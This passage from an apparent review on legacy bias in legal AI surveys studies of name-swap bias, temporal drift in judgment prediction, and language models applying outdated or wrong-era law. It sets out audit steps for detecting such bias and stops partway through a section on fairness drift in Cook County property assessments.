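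Some of the keywords were names, so the model could learn from them as well as from the alleged offence. One case in the paper has the keyword "Mohammad" next to the Hindi words for cow slaughter and animals. When the researchers swapped Hindu and Muslim names, the predicted chance of a bail denial differed by an average of 23.7 percentage points. The gap was 48 points for theft and 38 for dowry cases, but only 7.1 for murder and 5.4 for drugs.

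The direction of the effect is much less certain than its size. Across eleven murder cases where the model had denied bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to a grant 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. Across three dowry cases where it had granted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to a denial 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues conclude that the model favours Hindus in murder cases and disfavours them in dowry cases. However, Hindu names caused more changes in both sets of cases, which would also happen if the researchers tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones. They give only examples of the names they used, not a full list.

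They also say their results are not evidence of bias in India's courts. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the model had more Hindu cases to learn from, which is representation bias in Sargent and Weber's sense. The study shows that a name can affect the output of a simple model trained on judgments. It does not compare older cases with newer ones, so it gives no reason to think that the cause is an attitude the courts have abandoned.

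*Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca, 2024) shows how easily an ordinary word can look like prejudice. The researchers took English terms that experts had marked as undesirable for describing people, translated them into German, French and Italian, and searched for them in about 85,000 Swiss cases. They then checked which terms appeared in dismissed cases more often than chance would explain.

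The French word for victim, "victime", appeared 3,928 times in the training texts, and 79.7% of the texts containing it came from dismissed cases, compared with 76.2% of all cases. A language model trained on the judgments learned this association. "Victime" and its German equivalent "Opfer" consistently pushed its prediction towards dismissal, even in some cases the court had approved. But "victim" is a neutral word in a judgment, and Wehnert and colleagues conclude that they found quirks of legal language rather than social bias. The word may be linked to dismissal because people convicted of violent crimes often appeal and usually lose.

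Other words in their results support this caution. The German word for housewife was associated with approval and the Italian one with dismissal, while the French word for Arab was associated with dismissal and a German equivalent with approval. A prejudice shared by all Swiss judges would be unlikely to reverse depending on the language of the judgment. The researchers also applied a loose threshold of 10% to a long list of words, so some of the associations are probably due to chance. Even if the associations were real, the study does not divide the cases by date, so it could not show whether they are old.

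### Whether current models change the outcome

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test on court cases in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, or the judge's age. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 language models, which had to set a prison sentence. The changed fact should make no legal difference, so any consistent change in the sentence is evidence of bias.

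In the main analysis, changing a fact altered the outcome in more than 15% of judgments on average. Much of that could be random, so the researchers also counted how many facts shifted sentences in a consistent direction. Of the 96 values tested, about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and fourteen of fifteen models had significantly more. Where the defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient to women, and where household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions.

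The more accurate models were also more biased, which suggests that models learning to predict court decisions also learn whom the courts favour. Accuracy was still poor, with predicted sentences off by more than five years on average. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, although most of the models tested were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step before answering.

Some models changed the sentence when the researchers changed a party's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments do not usually mention. The models must have learned that association elsewhere, so removing every old judgment from the training data would not necessarily remove the association.

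Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested family law. They described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. In each version one parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence. Half the time the parents were called Adam and Eve, and half the time Parent 1 and Parent 2. The figures are the average percentage of care that went to the parent with the problem:

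| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

Eve did better than Adam with every model. But Eve, like the unnamed Parent 2, had also taken parental leave and earned less, so the fairer measure is how much the gap between the parents grows when they have names, shown in the last column. By this measure, Llama 3.3 has no gender bias and two other models have a modest one. The true effect could be larger, because a model may guess from the parental leave that Parent 2 is the mother, even without names. The measured bias could also be noise, since Harašta and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

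Claude Haiku's large gap comes mostly from a few strange results. When Eve had been violent to Adam, the model gave her 68% of the care, while a violent Parent 2 got 30%. It is hard to see why any model would give most of the care to the violent parent. The 68% is close to the 70% that the other parent received in the neutral version, and controlling behaviour towards the children produced a similar reversal (60% against 38%). Some answers may have been recorded for the wrong parent. The researchers generally did not keep the models' full replies, so checking this would require a new run.

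Language models show a similar lean towards women when they judge everyday disputes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) covers posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, which is a moral question rather than a legal one. Changing the gender of the people involved usually left the verdict the same, but when the verdict changed, the change favoured women more often than men with every model tested.

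Identity can also make almost no difference to a model's predictions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced a person's whole demographic identity in the prompt and asked a small model to predict that person's opinions. The predictions moved by less than 2% of the model's total error, and by 3.9% in a version trained to follow instructions. Because the test used opinion questions, it does not contradict the Chinese results, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with biased representations will make biased decisions.

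None of these recent tests compares eras, even though custody practice changes over time. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model that favours Eve may have learned the practice of 2012, which would be legacy bias, or that of 2024, when mothers still received sole custody in most cases.

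## Predicting cases after the law has changed

Researchers have to train a model on one period and test it on a later one to find out whether it carries earlier law into new cases, but for years few did. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, points out that most studies claiming to predict judicial decisions only classified judgments that courts had already made. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review of 171 such papers, which found that only 12 predicted decisions. Many of the others gave the model text that included the verdict.

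The same group's earlier experiments on the European Court of Human Rights show how much dates can matter. Their model learned which words and short phrases in a case file went with a finding that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. With equal numbers of violations and non-violations in the data, guessing would be right half the time. When cases from all years were mixed together, the model was right about 77% of the time on the three articles of the Convention with the most cases. When it learned only from earlier cases and predicted later ones, its average accuracy was between 58% and 68%, and it fell further as the gap in time grew.

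With the longest gap, between training cases up to 2005 and test cases from 2016 and 2017, the model also had much less training data, which probably explains part of the fall. The drop was especially large for Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence. Correspondence has changed a great deal in 40 years, so changed circumstances may explain this drop more than changed law. New judges may also have contributed, since a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time.

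*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, later presented a website that forecasts the court's judgments from documents the court publishes early in a case, often years before the decision.

### Ukrainian courts before and after the invasion

In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) ran a much larger test, using about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine's national court register. Ovcharov divided the decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The models predicted from the facts of a case whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three.

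The results are in macro-F1, a measure that gives each outcome equal weight however common it is. For each outcome it combines precision *P*, the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the real cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a model predicts 100 dismissals, 60 of them correctly, and the court dismissed 120 claims, *P* is 0.6, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, here multiplied by 100. Guessing at random among three equally common outcomes would score about 33.

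These are the scores for the two general-purpose models, XLM-R Base and the larger XLM-R Large:

| Model and training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| Base, 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| Base, 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| Large, 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| Large, 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
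| Large, 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The larger model trained on pre-war data scored 68.2 on cases from its own period but 41.0 on cases since the invasion, not far above guessing. Recent cases are harder for every model, though, and even the large model trained on them scored only 59.1. Comparing models on the same test cases gives a fairer estimate of how much the old training data lowered scores. The difference is 18.1 points for the large model (59.1 minus 41.0) and 13.4 for the smaller one.

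In the other direction, the large model trained on cases from after the invasion scored 68.6 on pre-war cases, about the same as the one trained on pre-war cases.

Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive. Legislators add new statutes and procedures more often than they abolish old ones entirely, so recent judgments still contain most of the older law, while judgments from 2010 contain nothing about martial law. Consistent with this, the smaller model's F1 score fell most for dismissals, by 21.8 points, which Ovcharov attributes to new grounds for dismissal under martial law.

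Part of that fall has a simpler explanation. Only 22% of the pre-war decisions in the data are dismissals, whereas Ovcharov selected equal numbers of the three outcomes for the later periods. A model trained on the pre-war set will therefore tend to predict too few dismissals in the later periods, even if the grounds for dismissal have not changed.

### What the Ukrainian scores leave open

The change in Ukraine had little to do with social attitudes. War closed courts and altered deadlines, and the legislature reformed procedure in 2017. The study is good evidence that a model trained on old judgments can become much less accurate, but not that it revives an abandoned prejudice. The study also does not compare errors between groups. A model's macro-F1 score could fall by the same 27 points whether it made random mistakes for everyone or consistently dismissed the claims of one group.

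A model may score low because it applied old rules, or because a wartime provision was missing from its training data, leaving it without useful information. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need cases where the old and new rules lead to different outcomes, and would have to count how often the model predicted the outcome under the old rule.

The study reports scores for models tested on their own period in two tables, and the two sets differ by up to 2.8 points for the general models. For example, the large model's pre-war score is 67.1 in one table and 68.2 in the other. Differences this small cannot explain a fall of 27 points, but they are a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

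A much simpler model, which counts the words in a judgment and gives more weight to those that are rare in other judgments, also did better. On cases from the period it was trained on, it averaged 79.8, against 63.4 and 64.7 for the two XLM-R models. Ovcharov suggests that it benefited from using the whole text, whereas XLM-R uses only the first 512 word fragments and splits Ukrainian legal terms into several pieces.

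The word-count model may also have picked up phrases that reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) found that such phrases can be enough for a high score. On claims from UK employment tribunals, a model that used only 200 suspect phrases, such as "respondents failed to", outperformed law PhD students who specialised in employment law. But the full model did almost as well as before when the researchers removed those phrases and retrained it, so they may not fully explain a high score. In Ukraine, the word-count model lost about as much over time as the large XLM-R model (27.9 points), so the decline is probably not specific to one type of model.

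Two other attempts to make the models more durable did little. Versions of XLM-R already trained on a large collection of legal text lost only 11 to 12 points, mainly because they started lower. The large legal version, trained before the war, scored 42.0 on cases since the invasion, almost the same as the general one. First training the smaller general model on Swiss judgments raised its scores by 3 to 10 points in all three periods, but it still lost 21 points between the first period and the last.

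### Retraining in date order

Ovcharov also trained models on all three periods in sequence, once from oldest to newest and once from newest to oldest. The table gives the scores after the first stage and after the last:

| Order and model | Pre-war cases | Cases since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, Base | 65.0 → 71.2 | 43.2 → 59.7 |
| Oldest first, Large | 70.1 → 71.9 | 41.6 → 60.6 |
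| Newest first, Base | 69.0 → 68.4 | 59.5 → 45.2 |
| Newest first, Large | 70.4 → 73.8 | 62.1 → 49.9 |

Training in date order brought the models up to date without making them worse on old cases. Training in reverse order made them lose much of what they had learned about recent cases. A court that trains an existing model further on a batch of newly digitised judgments from 2010 could therefore make it worse at predicting this year's decisions.

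But the older judgments contributed little to the result on new cases. After all three stages, the large model scored 60.6 on cases since the invasion, against 59.1 when trained on that period alone, and the smaller model did no better than before. The advantage of the full sequence is that one model can handle both old and new cases. Ovcharov ran the date-order sequence only twice for each model and the reverse sequence once, so small differences may be due to chance.

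### When the older law is the right one

A court in 2023 may have to decide a dispute about a guarantee that someone gave in 2016. If the legislature changed the law on guarantees in 2021, the court will usually apply the law as it stood in 2016. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new law generally governs only what happens after it takes effect, because people could not have followed a rule that did not yet exist.

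When the old law still governs a dispute, a model that produces the old rule is correct and has no legacy bias. The date of the judgment matters less than the date of the events behind the dispute. There are exceptions. China's transitional rules for its new Civil Code, for example, let a court apply the Code to earlier events if the old law had no provision on the matter or if the Code better protects the parties' rights.

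*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify which law applies to a case after the law has changed. At the start of 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes, including the Contract Law, the Marriage Law and the Succession Law. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the articles that applied. Each of the four runs used 100 random cases of each kind.

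The score is the number of articles that the model names in the right version, divided by the number of distinct provisions that either the model or the court used. Suppose the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law. If a model names one of them, along with the Civil Code's version of the other and one irrelevant article, it scores 1/3. This is stricter than counting the cases in which the model chose the right statute.

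All nine models scored above 70% where the Code applied and below 25% where older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code in a case that older law governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse. These models wrongly applied new law to old events, which is the opposite of what the Ukrainian results might suggest.

### Hints about timing

The models had basic knowledge of the old law. Huang and colleagues showed them the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or from an earlier statute. One question was about who can inherit in a dead relative's place. The old Succession Law allowed this only for the descendants of a dead child, while the Code also allows it for the children of a dead brother or sister. The models identified the right statute in 88% to 100% of 50 such questions. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions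 about when the Code applies.

These questions were much easier than the cases. Each had only two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right, and each made it obvious that there were two versions to choose between. A case file contains many dates, and it is seldom clear from the file that one of them decides which law applies.

The researchers then gave the models a short reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity. A longer hint also explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions. The results for five of the models, all in a mode that reasons before answering, were:

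| Model | New-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, reminder | Old-law cases, reminder and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |

The reminder stated no rule and gave no information about the case, yet most of these models gained 18 points or more, so they evidently could already name many of the old articles. Without a hint, the best old-law score of any original configuration was 29.2%, from a small Qwen model that did not reason before answering. The reasoning version of the same model scored 2.0% without a hint, and more reasoning helps little if it starts from the assumption that the Code applies.

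The hints also made four models less certain of the next word in passages about which law applied. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reconsidering a choice they had made too quickly. That is plausible, but uncertainty about the next word does not show that a model weighed two statutes against each other.

A more serious doubt is that the researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that simply pushed models towards older statutes would also raise those scores, but it would lower scores on new-law cases. Results for newer models suggest such a trade-off. Without a hint, switching GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to medium effort raised its score on old-law cases from 12.4% to 41.0% but lowered its score on new-law cases from 78.8% to 68.2%. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model probably got better at telling the cases apart. Still, 41.0% was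 the highest old-law score among the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, all of which scored higher on new-law cases.

Why the models favor the Code is unknown. One possibility is that people who ask a chatbot a legal question usually want the current law, and developers train the models to answer accordingly. The instruction in this test was to identify which provisions "should apply", with no mention of time, so a model that ignored the dates in the facts could easily have treated it as a question about current law.

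### Precedents that a later court has overruled

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States also change the law by overruling their own precedents. The text of the old opinion does not show that it is no longer good law. That information is in a later opinion, often a very long one.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave language models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions and asked them to name every case that each decision overruled. They used 236 decisions that explicitly overruled at least one earlier case, with a median length of about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while the three weaker models scored between 1% and 33%.

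Some models did much worse on older decisions:

| Date of the overruling decision | Number of decisions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 25% | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 39% | 75% | 82% |

GPT-5's decline is too large to be due to chance, even with only 17 decisions in the earliest group, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that consist mostly of modern texts. GPT-5 may also have learned about well-known recent rulings from textbooks and news, in which case it did not have to find the answer in the opinion.

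If GPT-5 misses an overruling from 1870, it may treat the earlier precedent as valid and apply the old rule to a new case. But the study measured reading comprehension and did not ask the models to decide new cases, so it cannot show how often they would have relied on the overruled precedent.

The researchers also asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 answered yes in 75% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown" instead. When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time. That may show a grasp of chronology, but a model that tends to answer no would also do well here, and GPT-5 answered no to the original question 55 times when the right answer was yes.

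All five models are now out of date, and newer ones may read long opinions better.

### Which error to expect

A model is most likely to apply old law when a rule changes after its training data ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with questions about German statutes that have different answers under the old and new versions of a provision. In one question, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 to object to a notice of termination. An email has been enough since January 2025, but before then it would have been invalid because the objection had to be in writing with a signature.

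GPT-5.1 gave the right outcome on 40% of 115 questions about legal changes made after the models' training, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%, when neither could look up the law. They applied the right version of the provision fully correctly in only 14% and 5% of answers, respectively. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, and guessing would have got about half of those right. GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and its score below 50% suggests that it was following the old rule, as Prior and colleagues also conclude. With access to the statutes in force on the relevant date, both models gave the right outcome more than 80% of the time.

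A model might also apply old law after it has learned about the change, if older judgments greatly outnumber newer ones. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, suspect this happens in Indian contract law. Before a 2018 amendment, Indian courts could choose whether to order a party to carry out a contract, but now they generally have to if the other side asks. On ten cases about this change, ChatGPT was right in seven, Perplexity in six and Meta AI in five. All three did better on long-settled points of contract law.

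Ten cases are too few to establish the cause. The law is also less settled than a test with one right answer implies. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. A chatbot that applied the old rule to a 2015 contract may have given a defensible answer.

A model that has learned both versions of a law can also make the opposite error and apply the new version to old events. Another German question concerns a driver whom police stopped on 3 March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving. An officer ordered a blood test without asking a judge, although one was available. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment of August 2017 allows it. A model that applies the current text would approve a search that violated the driver's rights under the law then in force.

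Without web search, newer models gave the right outcome on 35% to 50% of 113 such questions. Web search helped some of them, but it worked much better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines mostly return the current text. Without it, the difference between earlier and later events was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a built-in preference for new law is therefore weaker for Germany than for China. One reason may be that the Chinese reform put everything into a single famous Code, which a model can cite by default, while a German amendment often changes a few words in a section that keeps its number.

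*NitiBench+* (2026) measures more directly how the wrong version of a law affects models' answers. Using Thai law, it compared the answers models gave when they received the current text with those they gave when they received the text in force at the time of the events. The older text raised scores by 0.25 points for amended provisions and by 0.79 for repealed ones. Where the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01. The effect is probably larger for repealed provisions because the current law may contain nothing on the point.

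Even a model that has the right texts and can identify when each was in force still has to determine which one applies to a case. Suppose two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019. If one of them failed to make a delivery due in 2020, the old Contract Law applies. If it instead missed a delivery due in 2022, the Code applies, because the dispute is about performance after the Code took effect. The contract is the same in both cases, so the model has to work out which event the dispute is about, and it can't do that from a statement that the legislature repealed the Contract Law in 2021.

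Only the first of these errors, applying an old rule to events that a new rule governs, can be legacy bias. If a developer tried to prevent it by making the system always favour the newest law, the system would get the case about the tenant's email right but the case about the driver's blood test wrong.

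## How legacy bias is detected

Old records are only one of many reasons a prediction can be wrong or unfair. An auditor who suspects legacy bias can work through seven steps that each narrow down the possible explanations. The order matters because later steps use the dates from the first step and the gaps from the third.

### Step 1: Date the records

The auditor lists the changeover dates and marks every label, predictor and document as coming from before or after them. One person's file can contain both kinds. Suppose a court convicted a man of possession in 2015, the state legalised the drug in 2021, and police rearrested him for theft in 2023. The rearrest is a label from after the change, while the possession conviction is a predictor from before it.

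Some labels cover time both before and after a change in norms. If the label is rearrest within a year, a person released six months before the change spent half of that year under each norm. Such cases belong in a separate group. For judgments, the auditor also needs the date of the underlying events, since a court in 2023 may have been right to apply the law in force in 2016.

When policing or attitudes change gradually, the auditor can leave out the transition years and compare the periods before and after. It is best to choose the dates before looking at any results, because an auditor who tests twenty dates has a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious jump, if the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

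Dating the records shows where an old norm could have entered the data. It does not show that the norm affected any prediction.

### Step 2: Test on later cases

In a random split, cases from every year go into both the training set and the test set, so the model has already learned from the period it is tested on. A chronological split trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones, which is closer to how a court would use the model.

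*EUROPA* (Salaün, Piedboeuf and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between random and chronological splits on judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The model wrote keyphrases that say what a case is about, such as "old-age insurance", rather than predicting outcomes. For phrases that appear in the judgment itself, its F1 score was 41.5 with a random split and 27.4 with a chronological split, where the training judgments ended in 2010 and the test judgments began in 2016. The random split therefore overstated the model's score on new cases by 14.1 points.

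Part of that drop may be due to the number of keyphrases rather than the law. The later judgments average 10.5 keyphrases and the training judgments only 5.4, so a model that has learned to write about five will miss many of those in the later judgments.

Some bail research still uses random splits. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested their models on a random fifth of 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020, assuming that changes over that period were negligible. They may be right, but that assumption cannot be checked with a random split.

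A chronological split, which trains a model on older cases and tests it on newer ones, can show that the model has become less accurate over time, as it did for Ovcharov's Ukrainian models. It can't show why, or which people the errors affect. An auditor can learn a little more by splitting the data at the date of the reform and then at other dates when nothing was reformed. An unusually large drop in accuracy at the reform date suggests that the reform, or something else that happened at the same time, caused it.

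### Step 3: Check calibration by group and period

In a hypothetical county, police stopped making arrests for drug possession on 1 January 2022, but the courts still use a bail score built on cases from 2020 and 2021. In each two-year period, the courts released 1,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B. For simplicity, the model gives everyone in a group the same chance of rearrest.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
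|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, both periods | 42% | 20% | 24.4% |
| Rearrested, 2020–2021 | 42% | 20% | 24.4% |
| Rearrested, 2022–2023 | 28% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy, 2020–2021 | 58% | 80% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy, 2022–2023 | 72% | 80% | 78.4% |

Accuracy here is the share of people the model classifies correctly when a prediction above 50% counts as "will be rearrested". No one's prediction is above 50%, so the model classifies everyone as "will not be rearrested" and is correct for everyone whom police do not rearrest. Its accuracy therefore rises when rearrests fall, even though its predictions for group A are now 50% too high.

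Overall calibration barely reveals the problem either. Group A makes up only a fifth of the defendants, so the county would see a modest error, with 24.4% predicted and 21.6% observed. The problem becomes obvious only when the auditor separates the results by both group and period. The auditor needs the earlier period because if the model already overpredicted for group A in 2020, a reform in 2022 could not be the cause.

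This check revealed the overprediction in the Chicago cohort study. It shows who is affected and by how much, but not why the rearrest rate fell.

### Step 4: Compare the coefficients

The auditor next fits the same kind of model, with the same predictors, separately to the cases before and after the change. If a predictor has the weight *b* and the standard error *SE* (the typical size of the error due to chance), the difference between the periods can be tested with

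*z* = (*b*_after − *b*_before) / √(*SE*_before² + *SE*_after²)

If the weight on an earlier drug conviction falls from 0.50 to 0.20, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12, then *z* is −0.30/0.156, or about −1.9. Its size is just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so even a fall of more than half could be due to chance.

A formula from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, connects the weights to unfairness. It applies to scores that add up weighted predictors, and it compares people from two groups who would behave the same way if released. The average gap between their scores is

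Δ = Σ Γ*ₖ*β*ₖ*

where β*ₖ* is the weight on predictor *k*, and Γ*ₖ* is how much higher that predictor is in one group than in the other among people who would behave the same. If Black defendants have 0.5 more drug convictions on average than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction adds 4 percentage points, this predictor adds 2 points to the gap. For a conventional model of bail in New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated a total gap of 2.5 points.

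Legacy bias can affect both parts of the formula. Labels recorded under an old drug law can inflate the weight β, and old convictions can inflate the difference Γ. If refitting the model on new cases cut the weight to 1 point, the predictor would still add 0.5 points to the gap as long as the old convictions stayed on file.

The comparison works only for models with a readable list of weights, which excludes random forests and language models. Even for models with such a list, a change in one weight is weak evidence about that predictor alone, as in the Chicago study.

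### Step 5: Train with and without the old data

In the invented county, a model trained on both periods would predict 35% for group A and 20% for group B. A model trained only on 2022 and 2023 would predict 28% and 20%. Leaving out the old data lowers the score of everyone in group A by 7 percentage points and changes nothing for group B. If the county recommends detention at 30% or higher, it would recommend detaining everyone in group A under the first model but not under the second.

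The second model is also trained on half as many cases, which alone could change its predictions. The auditor can check this by training a third model on a random half of the combined data. In the county, this model would again predict about 35% for group A, so the age of the records, rather than their number, explains the difference. In practice, the amount of data has less predictable effects. In a study of intensive-care patients, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that adding more data did not necessarily bring larger gains for a given group.

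This test is expensive for language models because each comparison requires training a model from scratch. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran it on small models in *Under the Influence*. In one experiment, they removed from the training text every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The original model had learned about 113 of the facts that its training text supported. The model trained without the removed sentences still got more than half of those facts right.

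Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. But like the Chinese sentencing tests, the result suggests that a stereotype could remain after the old opinions that state it are deleted.

Comparing a model trained with the old data to one trained without it gives the most direct evidence that old records change people's scores. It does not show that the scores from the model trained without the old data are correct.

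### Step 6: Swap identities and dates

In an identity swap, the auditor changes a name, pronoun or recorded race, leaves the rest of the case alone and compares the outputs. Earlier swap tests on legal models found some large effects and some close to zero. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should also run the original text repeatedly to see how much the output varies by chance.

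Testing an algorithm by swapping a defendant's race can miss bias that works through other predictors. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) studied an algorithm that did not use race as an input, so swapping a defendant's race would not have changed its recommendations. The algorithm still recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested.

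Changing people's recorded race can even shift predictions in the opposite direction to the gap between groups. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on US Justice Department data about reoffending. One model's rate of predicting no reoffending was 4.9 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. But when Joshi changed white people's recorded race to Black, 265 of 10,949 predictions changed, all from reoffending to not reoffending. The gap must therefore have come from other predictors, perhaps earlier arrests.

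Swapping the date in a case is a better way to test whether a model applies old law. In the earlier German example, a tenant's objection by email is valid in February 2025 but would have been invalid in December 2024. A model that treats both emails as invalid is applying the old rule to new events, and one that treats both as valid is applying the new rule to old events. The auditor should also try two dates with no change of law between them. If the answer still changes, the model is reacting to the date itself.

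Neither kind of swap shows whether a model learned its answer from old records or recent ones.

### Step 7: Trace a prediction to old records

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model. For a training example *z* and a prediction *z*′, the estimate is

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = *g*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g* is the gradient, a list of how much the model's error on that text would change if each of the model's internal numbers increased slightly. *H* describes how the gradients change as those numbers change. An old judgment gets a high score if training on it would move those numbers in a direction that also makes the new prediction more likely. *H* is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

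The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation. Sindlinger and colleagues had better results. Their retraining had shown which facts the model learned from the removed sentences, so they could check whether the method identified those sentences. On average, the method scored those sentences higher than other text. But of the ten sentences it ranked highest for a fact, at most 35% connected the two halves of that fact. In one setting, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one half.

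For some grammatical patterns, up to 86% of the method's top ten results were of the right kind. For another pattern, only 30% were, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. All these models were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the models that lawyers use.

Different attribution methods also give different results about which training documents mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods, some based on gradients and others on the model's internal states or on shared words. Results from different types of method agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. An expert witness could therefore choose the method that ranked first the documents that best supported their case.

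Because of these problems, a high score for a 1955 opinion is weak evidence that the opinion caused a prediction. Adding up the scores of all documents from before the changeover date is more reasonable, since the method works better on average than for single documents. The auditor can then remove the most suspicious group of documents and repeat step 5 on a small model.

Other tools highlight the words in a new case that most affected the prediction. They do not identify training records, and they can become less reliable on newer texts. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight such tools on news, reviews and fact-checking. As the texts got newer, some tools became better at identifying the words the model relied on and others became worse.

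### Fairness drift

A model can pass an audit and later become unfair without anyone changing it, a problem called fairness drift. The error for group A in the invented county is an example, because the model stayed the same while police changed whom they arrested.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured legacy bias in property taxes in Cook County, Illinois. The county taxes each home based on an estimate of its value, which is generally kept for three years. The county had long valued cheap homes too highly compared with expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the slope of the log assessment ratio (assessed value divided by sale price) against the log sale price was −0.46. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its assessment ratio was therefore about 27% lower (2^−0.46 is 0.73).

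Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones. The system became fairer even though it still used the 2017 assessed values. The slope moved to −0.38, which reduces the 27% to about 23%.

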